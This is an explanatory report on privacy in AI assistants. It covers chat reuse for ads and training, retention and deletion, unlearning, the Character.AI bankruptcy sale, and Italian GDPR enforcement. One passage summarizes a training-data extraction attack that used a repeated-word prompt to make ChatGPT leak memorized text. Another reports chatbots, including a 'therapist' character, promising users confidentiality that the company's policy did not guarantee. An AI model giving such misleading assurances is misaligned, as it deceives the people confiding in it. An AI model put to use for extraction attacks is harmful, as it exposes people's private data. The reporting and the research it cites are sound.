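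Such a ban would apply to the act of classification, so a provider could not defend itself by pointing out that the user volunteered every clue or that it deleted the chat an hour later. The ban would fill a gap in Europe too. The EU's AI Act prohibits most systems that infer emotions at work or in education, but it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the prohibition does not cover inferences from typed conversation.

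An absolute ban would be unworkable, however. A model that answers a bereaved user gently has in some sense recognized their grief, and few people would want it to stop. OpenAI would also have to stop identifying lonely users, so it could no longer keep ads away from them. A narrower rule could forbid providers to record emotional labels or use them for sales and retention, but still allow a model to respond to a user's emotions. The rule would need careful wording. Zweifel-Keegan points out that chatbots process a prompt in several hidden steps and may log them, so a law that covers only "inputs" and "outputs" could miss a label created in between.

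### Reuse for advertising

Companies can use conversations with an assistant for purposes the user never had in mind. When a company wants to reuse personal data without fresh consent, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect those people, and what safeguards exist.

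Advertising does badly on most of these points. Someone who asks how to sleep better doesn't expect to be sold a mattress, and people confide more in a chatbot than in a search box. This is probably part of why Meta and OpenAI have held back personalized advertising in the European Union. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) lists the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea as places where Meta doesn't use AI chats for ads.

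Elsewhere, Meta combines Meta AI chats with existing data such as likes and follows. Users cannot opt out, according to iAfrica's *Meta to use AI interactions for personalized ads content starting Dec 16*, but they can adjust their ad preferences. Meta doesn't carry WhatsApp chats over to other accounts unless the user has added WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center, the page that links a person's Meta accounts.

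The sensitive topics that Meta excludes from ad selection closely match the GDPR's list of specially protected data. They leave out a good deal, including debt, loneliness and divorce, which are the sort of weaknesses a manipulative advertiser would want to know about. OpenAI's exclusions address this risk better because they cover loneliness and serious financial hardship, and the company also bans gambling ads.

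ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its Free and Go plans. Zoltan reports that the ads had reached 89 countries by October 21, 2026. Advertisers supply what OpenAI calls "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and OpenAI's system matches these against the current chat. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but never the chats. Because the matching continues when personalization is off, a law against advertising profiles would still allow much of this business, while a law against reusing conversations for advertising would stop it.

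In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* warned that chat logs would attract advertisers. OpenAI had said it was not then interested in putting ads in ChatGPT conversations, but it began testing ads about fifteen months after the warning. Purpose limitation exists for situations like this, in which someone who confided in ChatGPT in 2024 could not have known that their words might later help select an ad.

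Google states that it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads and will communicate any change clearly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats a commitment to keep Claude free of ads and not to sell users' data. The companies can change these policies.

### Reuse to increase engagement

Providers can also study conversations to find out what keeps people talking. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads create a motive to do this, even if they appear in a separate box, because revenue grows with the time people spend and how often they return. Yet the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with OpenAI, and the subscriptions it sells create a similar motive, but its point about the incentive is plausible. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports an internal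 OpenAI target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. OpenAI states as a principle that it does not "optimize for time spent".

Purpose limitation is weakest when companies reuse personal data to tune an assistant for engagement, because this use fits easily into ordinary descriptions of product development. Google, for instance, tells Europeans that it has a legitimate interest in measuring how people use Gemini "to better tailor user experience". A purpose worded this way could cover making the assistant quicker and more accurate as well as making it harder to leave.

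Much of the tuning doesn't require the content of conversations. A provider can test two personalities on two groups of users and keep the one that brings more people back the next day. The GDPR doesn't apply to the totals from such a test if they are properly anonymized. A legislature that wants to prevent this tuning would do better to explicitly forbid engagement as a purpose, or to regulate the resulting design, than to rely on the general rule.

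### Reuse for model training

Training is closer to the original purpose than advertising is because, as providers argue, a better model may give the same user better answers. However, most of the benefit goes to the company and to other people.

All four of these providers train on consumer chats unless the user takes some step to prevent it:

| Provider | Use of assistant chats for advertising | How to keep chats out of training |
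|---|---|---|
| Meta | Selects ads on its other services, in most regions | No switch in Meta AI itself; other opt-out channels exist |
| OpenAI | Selects ads in ChatGPT on the Free and Go plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Google | None from the Gemini app | Turn off "Keep activity" or use temporary chats |
| Anthropic | None | Turn off the training setting |

These switches have exceptions. If a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off submits feedback, Google may use up to the last 24 hours of their chats to improve its models. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of consumers who had opted in, but reversed that default in 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). After a user opts out, it still uses conversations that its systems flag for safety review and conversations that the user reports. The exception for flagged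 conversations is also in the version of its terms effective July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms. That exception could apply to the woman with the eating disorder, since a conversation about self-starvation is likely to be flagged.

Google has human reviewers check a subset of Gemini conversations for quality and safety, and asks users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Google doesn't use voice recordings to improve its services unless the user opts in, so they are better protected than text.

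### What the Stanford researchers found in the policies

The most systematic study of these practices, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), comes from a group at Stanford and covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the documents that appeared there, which gave them 28 documents in total. They coded the texts by hand because they didn't trust language models to do it accurately, and a second team member checked each person's coding. They used categories from California's privacy statute, some from the GDPR, and some new ones for AI.

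They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Their conclusion about Amazon rests on a notice in the chatbot's interface, because the company's written policies didn't mention training. Business customers were usually excluded unless they opted in. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats. Google included chats from 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, while Microsoft excluded logged-in minors and Anthropic didn't accept minors as users.

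Only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and sensitive data from chats before training. Anthropic has since stated in its *Updates to our consumer terms* that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. King and colleagues regard such filters as a minimum. A filter may remove a diagnosis but leave a long conversation about how the person became ill, which can reveal more than the diagnosis.

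A study of AI companies' privacy policies found that the main policies left out much of the information needed to understand the companies' data practices. Piecing together OpenAI's practices alone took six documents. The study also found that companies with many services gave themselves permission to use data from one to train or personalize another. This makes purpose limitation hard to apply, because a purpose that covers every product doesn't restrict which of them can use the data.

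The researchers studied companies' written policies, which can differ from practice in either direction. When a company wrote that it "may" train on some data, they generally assumed that it did unless it stated otherwise. This is a reasonable way to read a legal document, but it could overstate how much training happens. Several policies have changed since May 2025, so the study is now more reliable evidence about disclosure than about any particular company.

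In testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025, King (2025) warned that people were giving sensitive health information to chatbots that the US health privacy statute doesn't cover, and that large platforms were considering how to make money from it in other parts of their businesses. King asked Congress to end automatic enrollment in training, to make developers remove sensitive data from training sets, and to require design principles for both privacy and safety. King also called for developers to report measurements of privacy, safety and harm, and to give vetted researchers more access to chatbot data. Such access would address the main limit of the Stanford study, which is that outsiders can read the policies but can't see the practices behind them.

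### How a regulator could check

A regulator can start by asking companies how they use personal data. In 2026, a working group of Japan's communications ministry sent written questions to Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta and TikTok, then followed up on the replies. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026) reports that the group found that Meta uses adults' conversations with its AI for ads, and that LINE Yahoo shows ads that match a user's prompts and offers no way to opt out. All four companies acknowledged that they do not automatically delete the data when a user refuses targeted ads, and may keep using it for other purposes.

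Some of Meta's answers remained confidential, including the one about how its AI features handle the content of private messages. When one member of the group objected that some of the withheld answers didn't look secret, the ministry checked with Meta, which cited trade secrets, and the answers stayed unpublished. The group recommended that the ministry promptly examine how AI services actually use personal data for training and advertising.

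Outsiders with the right tools can observe the data that leaves a user's browser. Zoltan's site, PrivacyAffairs, examined US telehealth websites and found that OpenAI's measurement pixel, a piece of code that advertisers put on their own pages, had sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. Outsiders can't observe what happens inside OpenAI, so Zoltan advises readers to treat its assurance that ads don't affect answers as a promise.

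A data protection authority can go further, because the GDPR lets it demand information from a company and access to its systems. This could work quite well for memory. An inspector could create an account, mention an eating disorder, ask for a recipe a week later, and read what the software placed in the context window. To test advertising, the inspector could run pairs of accounts that differ in a single disclosure, such as a gambling debt, and compare the ads. This would take many pairs, since ads vary for other reasons, but it would also detect the use of a weakness that the system inferred and never stored.

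Training and engagement tuning are harder to inspect. An inspector would find it very hard to tell from a finished model whether it was trained on a particular person's chats, and so would depend on the provider's records of its training data. For engagement, the best evidence would be the provider's internal experiments, including what it measured, which version it chose, and why. A privacy regulator may not think to ask for those, and might doubt its authority to demand them if the figures are anonymous.

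### Where consent fails

Consent can't make up for weak limits on purpose if people never really make a choice. Most users keep the default settings, as King and colleagues point out, and companies decide how to present the choice. When Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats, it showed existing users a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and a training switch that was already on, according to Field in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", makes refusing seem slightly selfish. Under the GDPR, a pre-selected switch doesn't count as consent, but a provider that relies on legitimate interests for training doesn't need consent and only has to give people a way to object.

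Users who refuse a data use can also lose features or get less service. Google uses one setting, "Keep activity", both to save a user's chat history and to permit training on it. Someone who turns it off to avoid training also loses the connection to services such as Google Workspace and can no longer assign Gemini longer tasks. On ChatGPT's Free plan, a person can refuse ads without paying, but gets fewer messages and loses some features, including image generation. Providers may have good technical or financial reasons for such arrangements, but the arrangements make it doubtful that users who click "yes" have freely agreed to the data use itself.

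Consent is least reliable for inferred data. The woman who asked for a recipe can understand a request to remember her diagnosis, but she can't sensibly agree in advance to whatever a model might infer from when she writes at night, because neither she nor the provider knows what that will be. Google warns users that with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats, but a single switch covers both a favorite band and a psychiatric history.

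Some people whose data is collected never see a switch. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook records what others tell its AI about a user, including messages they have shared. If the woman's sister asks Meta AI how to support her through a relapse and pastes in their conversation, Meta receives an account of the woman's illness, and the sister cannot consent to that on the woman's behalf.

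## How long may conversations be kept, and can they be fully deleted?

If the woman with the eating disorder deletes her messages about the relapse, the copy her sister pasted into Meta AI will still exist. The provider of the woman's own assistant may also keep the messages where she can't see them, for a period she didn't choose.

The GDPR sets no maximum retention period, and the United States has no general federal limit, so providers set most periods themselves. One exception is the Federal Trade Commission's children's privacy rule, which, as amended in 2025, forbids companies to keep the data of children under 13 indefinitely. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in 2025, it announced that it would keep chats for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they refused.

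Article 17 of the GDPR also entitles people to have their data deleted on request in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent that the provider relied on. The provider normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, and a court can order it to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete.

### Where a deleted chat can survive

When a user deletes a chat in ChatGPT, it disappears from the sidebar immediately. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, compares this with OpenAI's help page on memory. A memory saved from the chat can remain until the user deletes it separately. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 more days, for safety and debugging.

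Deleting only the memory does not fully remove a fact from ChatGPT. The old chats stay in the user's history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user later turns memory back on. To remove the fact completely, the user has to find and delete every chat, archived chat and file that contains it, delete it from the memory summary, and disconnect any app where it appears.

Deleting a conversation from the live database doesn't remove it from the backups that providers keep so they can restore the service after a failure. Companies usually wait for newer backups to replace the old ones, because editing a backup is slow and can damage it. The UK's data protection regulator accepts this if the company tells people about it and doesn't use the old backups for anything else in the meantime. If the company restores a backup, it has to repeat all the deletions made since that backup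 was created, or the deleted chats will come back.

Users cannot delete some copies of their conversations because of steps the provider took to protect their privacy. As of 2025, Google kept copies of human-reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. Google had disconnected these copies from the user's account, so it could not match them to a deletion request.

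A company may keep data inferred from a conversation longer than the conversation itself. According to Anthropic's help pages in 2025, the company could keep a conversation that its systems had flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, but could keep the scores its safety classifiers assigned for up to seven years. A score contains none of the user's words, so a legal limit on keeping "conversations" might not cover it.

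In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. The government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it left written transcripts of them in some of its databases.

### Why a trained model may still hold a chat

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text more likely. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar or how people describe a headache. But if a passage is unusual or occurs many times, the adjustments can add up until the model can reproduce it word for word.

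Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a lot of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used statistical signs of memorization to pick 1,800 passages to check. About 600 were exact copies of training text. The copied passages included names, phone numbers and conversations from online chat rooms, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023, a team that included Carlini got ChatGPT to reveal training data by telling it to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced passages it had memorized. The team recovered more than 10,000 of these passages for about $200.

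The risk for any one conversation is probably small. Models memorize repeated text much more readily than text they have seen once, and most people's chats are unique. OpenAI also blocked the repeated-word trick after learning of it. But a provider can't easily prove that a particular chat is unrecoverable, because a failed attempt to extract it shows only that one method didn't work.

A model also keeps general habits it learned from users' chats, such as pleading with people not to leave. Nobody could trace such a habit to an identifiable person, so a right to deletion would hardly cover it.

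### What machine unlearning can and can't remove

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Retraining without the data is the surest method, but a provider can't retrain a large model each time someone asks for deletion.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster exact method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their answers. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model that used that person's data, starting from a version saved just before the data was used. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image-recognition task. The method has to be in place before training begins, and it suits large language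 models poorly because much of their ability comes from training one model on all the data.

Approximate methods start from a finished model, which a developer might, for instance, train further to make the unwanted text less likely. It is hard to tell whether the model has then lost the information or merely stopped producing it. *TOFU* (2024), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, tests this with 200 invented authors, who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. The researchers trained models on facts about all the authors, tried to remove the facts about some of them, and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those authors. None of the standard methods they tried made the models behave as if they had never learned the facts.

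Information can also return after unlearning appears to have worked. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers stored each parameter with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid much of its effect.

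Most of these unlearning methods need a copy of the data they are meant to remove, so a provider that deletes a conversation on time may be unable to make its model unlearn it. If the provider keeps a copy for this purpose, it has not deleted the conversation. It can avoid this conflict by leaving the conversation out of training, or by waiting to train on it until the user has had a fair chance to delete it.

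### Orders to destroy models

When a company has built a model with data that it obtained or used unlawfully, a regulator can require the company to delete the model as well as the data. The Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The agency alleged that Everalbum had turned on facial recognition by default for most users while implying that they had to opt in, and had used some of their photos to develop its own recognition technology. It also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the data in question and the models and algorithms it had built with users' data.

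In 2022 the agency reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The companies had allegedly collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and kept it until a parent asked them to delete it. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any models or algorithms built from it.

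These orders remove the benefit of the violation and avoid the technical question of whether anyone could extract a child's data from the model. But both companies agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide how far the agency's power extended. Neither stood to lose a general-purpose language model, and Everalbum had already closed the Ever app. If only a small part of an assistant's training data was unlawful, a court might hesitate to order the destruction of such an expensive model. It could order a narrower remedy if the provider had trained a general model first and added users' chats later, since the provider might be able to return to a version saved before the chats were added.

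The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

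If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, a regulator must decide whether the breach also makes later use of the model unlawful. Another company that deploys the model should have checked how the developer got the data. But if the developer properly anonymizes the model before deploying it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful. A regulator could still fine the developer for the training, but the developer would keep the product, whereas the American orders are stricter on this point.

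Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the Board lists deleting the model among the possible remedies. The Board makes this remedy subject to proportionality, so a regulator should first consider whether deleting part of the training data would be enough.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters for weeks or months. The company behind it, Character Technologies, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spent an average of about two hours a day on the platform. Some confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

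The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about litigation. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell, license or dispose of substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims. Disney had offered $20 million for a license to some of the technology, but the offer didn't include users' chats, which were left for another buyer.

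Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a notice of their concerns. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company held private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, and that several states had been investigating it since a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit. The states counted 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states wanted any buyer to honor users' earlier opt-outs. They also told the court about a "therapist" character that had promised testers anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

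American bankruptcy law gives such promises some protection, mainly when they appear in a privacy policy. In 2005 Congress restricted the sale of personal data by a bankrupt company whose policy, when the company files for bankruptcy, forbids passing the data to outsiders. The company can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on the sale. A company that has promised its users less therefore has more freedom to sell their data.

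*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on October 27 the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous". The policy permitted the transfer of personal data if someone bought the company, but the chatbot told users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission. The company had updated the policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer. The Trustee asked for an ombudsman and wanted the company to show what earlier versions had promised and how it had told users about the changes.

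The company replied that its policy already allowed the transfer. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Nobody had yet settled whether a sale would include the chats. On November 5 the company published a template contract for buyers of everything outside Disney's license. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the template included none of the nine conditions the states had set for anyone acquiring the platform and its data.

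On November 14 the company chose an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the day before. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bid was $10 million in cash and that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. The backer was later identified as Octave Fund I, an investment fund.

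*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Character.AI made promises about consent, age checks and minors in the signed contract, but these lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for afterward. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent and declaring that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. The buyer would therefore get the record of what the characters had told people without having to answer for it. Output liability can leave this gap when a provider fails, since claims against the old company may not follow the product to its new owner.

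By November 18, the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after all, at the states' urging. The Trustee selected Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. According to *Keeping Kids Safe*, an announcement by Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026), her task was to advise the court on how any sale would affect users' privacy. From November 18, 13 days remained before the auction to examine the records of a company with more than 21 million US accounts.

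The coalition, by then 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed its main objection on November 20. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the states objected that the contract would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data. Each chat was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. The states asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale.

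They also asked it to exclude the models trained on those data, citing earlier orders by the Federal Trade Commission. Character.AI states that it trains on users' interactions and that these may contain personal information. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* reports that the state's attorney general, in a separate lawsuit, accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to adjust its language model. Separating the affected models may be feasible, because Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied. Jones urged the court to review those records before allowing any sale.

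The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*. The assets for sale included the company's accounts with ad networks.

The auction took place on December 1, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won its license for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash. The company denied selling data to a data buyer and said that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

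The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, to the buyer. This is a real concession, but it may not cover all chats that users wrote as minors, which the states had asked the court to protect. A user who was 15 in 2022 is now an adult, so an exclusion based on current age would not protect their earlier chats. It would also miss children who gave a false age. The company did not promise to delete the data it excludes from the sale, and the sale includes the models.

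Both deals still need Judge Shannon's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, 2026. If the judge approves them, the company expects to close around December 31.

The closest precedent is the 2025 bankruptcy of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, which had about 13 million customers. The ombudsman was Neil Richards, one of the law professors who proposed a duty of loyalty. According to Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co*, Richards recommended asking customers to opt in, but the court allowed the sale. The company's privacy statement had long disclosed that data might be transferred in a sale, and the buyer agreed to keep the policy and add some protections. The ruling is somewhat encouraging for the states, because the court found that bankruptcy law does not broadly override state law. But Character.AI's opening bidder had promised its users much less than 23andMe's buyer did.

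### What a time limit would have left to sell

A retention limit would have applied long before the bankruptcy, without requiring action by a judge, an ombudsman or 42 attorneys general. A few dates are enough to estimate how much it would have removed. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and it ended open-ended chats for users it knew to be under 18 by November 25, 2025. The table assumes that the company deleted each message on schedule, counting from the day the user sent it.

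| Limit | Chats left at the auction on December 1, 2026 | Open-ended chats left from known minors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Those since November 1, 2026 | None |
| One year | Those since December 1, 2025 | None |
| Five years | All of them | All of them |

A five-year limit would have changed nothing, because the service was only four years old. A one-year limit would have removed the last of the known minors' open-ended chats six days before the auction, but about six weeks of them would still have been on the servers on the day of the bankruptcy filing.

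A 30-day limit would have removed far more. Character.AI had over 21 million accounts in the United States but only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of those accounts were probably inactive in any given month, and the limit would have left no chats in them. Even so, a user who spent two hours a day on the platform would have left about 60 hours of recent conversation for the buyer.

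A retention limit's starting point matters as much as its length. If the clock started at a user's last visit, even a 30-day limit would have left active users' entire histories intact, back to 2022. Legislators might prefer to start the clock there because many users want their characters to remember them. They could also let users choose to keep a history for longer, though providers would then have a reason to turn that option on by default. Whatever the limit, the lawsuits against Character.AI would have required it to keep some old chats as evidence.

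It is hard to tell how much a retention limit would have reduced the price. The winning bid covered the brand, the app and the models as well as the chats, and Disney was willing to pay $20 million for a license that included no chats. A buyer who wanted the conversations for advertising or training would presumably have paid less for one month of them than for four years.

None of the three limits would have removed what the models had already learned. A company can train on a message within days of receiving it, so even a 30-day limit leaves enough time. Risk scores and other inferred data would also have remained unless the law explicitly covered them. Only a law forbidding Character.AI to train on children's conversations would have kept them out of the models that Smirks and Pangs is buying.

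## What has GDPR enforcement changed in AI assistants?

European regulators can act against companion apps without waiting for a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. The GDPR lets a national data protection authority order a company to stop processing people's data, set conditions for restarting, and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used these powers against AI assistants more aggressively than any other.

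### Replika

Replika lets users create a virtual companion that acts as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered its American provider, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka closed the service there. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that ended the investigation, reports that at the time of the block, people could register with a name, an email address and a gender. Luka had no way to check their ages and didn't block users who made it clear that they were minors, so children risked receiving sexually explicit replies.

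In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions. Five concerned privacy and access. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, add an age gate, stop rejected children from trying again with a new birth date, make data rights easy to use, and submit a plan for keeping out under-18s. The sixth was a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies so the chatbot wouldn't repeat them.

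Luka told the Garante that it had also closed sexual conversations to anyone who wasn't already an active user on February 1, 2023. It promised to offer only a free version and a paid "romantic" version without sexual content in Italy. It also said its filters change the subject or offer self-help resources when a conversation turns to self-harm.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, based on the situation on the day of the block. On data, it found that Luka had broken Articles 5(1)(a) and 6 by not identifying a legal basis for each use of personal data, including the use of conversations to develop its model. It also found that Luka's privacy policy broke the transparency requirements in Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13. The policy was available only in English, gave no retention period, and was likely to mislead people about transfers of their data to the United States.

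The remaining findings concern risks to minors. The Garante found that the lack of age checks violated Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1), which cover data minimization and the duty to build data protection into a service. It reasoned that Luka had taken no measures to prevent or reduce the risks to minors and that, because Luka offered Replika only to adults, any data it collected from children was more than the service needed. The Garante also listed replies unsuitable for children as a shortcoming.

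The Garante never ruled on some of the questions that matter most for a companion app. Its 2023 order had also mentioned Article 9, which protects health data and other sensitive information. Luka argued that users give explicit consent when they volunteer such information in a chat. The Garante left Article 9 out of its formal charges in February 2024, so it did not decide whether that argument is correct. It also did not find that Luka kept conversations for too long. It objected that the policy didn't state a retention period, and the version in force at the time of the fine still didn't.

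The Garante also ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, because Luka's age checks were still deficient. Luka's court challenge to the decision is pending, according to a note in *AI* (2025), the Garante's announcement of the fine. In the same announcement, the Garante opened a second investigation, into how Luka trains its model.

### ChatGPT's suspension and fine

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on April 11, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered a set of measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

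In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis writes that within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training, and introduced an age verification system. He argues that OpenAI and other large AI companies would not have made such changes voluntarily. His claim is hard to prove, but the timing supports it in OpenAI's case.

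The fine took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and on November 2 ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Its findings overlapped heavily with those against Luka.

| Finding | Articles in the Replika decision | Articles in the ChatGPT decision |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified in time | 5(1)(a), 6 | 5(2), 6, for training |
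| Inadequate privacy policy | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 |
| No age checks | 5(1)(c), 24, 25(1) | 24, 25(1) |
| Failure to report a data breach to the Garante | None | 33 |
| Failure to run the campaign ordered in 2023 | None | 83(5)(e) |

None of these findings concerned how ChatGPT answered its users. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the same court annulled the entire decision.

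### The one-stop-shop rule

The annulment depended on which country's regulator could act. When a company processes the data of people in several EU countries, the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule (Article 56) makes one regulator the lead authority, based in the country where the company has its main or only establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The lead authority consults the other authorities concerned but normally adopts the decision itself. If a company has no establishment in the area, there is no lead authority, so each national regulator can act on its own territory.

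OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognized that subsidiary as OpenAI's single establishment on February 15, 2024. The recognition came 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it issued the fine.

The Garante tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the files on ongoing conduct and keeping the violations it considered finished by February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company under investigation creates its first European establishment before a final decision, the case moves to that country's authority. The opinion isn't binding, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide.

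The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing violations. The court replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only", and that if competence depended on whether a violation had ended, a judge would have to examine the merits before deciding who could hear the case. Other European authorities with open investigations of OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

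OpenAI won its appeal because the Garante lacked competence, so the court did not consider the company's nine other grounds. It never decided whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, including whether it had a legal basis for training and an adequate privacy policy, or whether the €15 million fine was too high.

### The gap that Christakis and Monga see

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga, criticized the full judgment soon after its publication. The paper accepts that the one-stop-shop can move a case to Ireland, but objects that the court never showed how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland has no such power, no authority does, and the ruling has ended enforcement against that conduct instead of moving it to Ireland.

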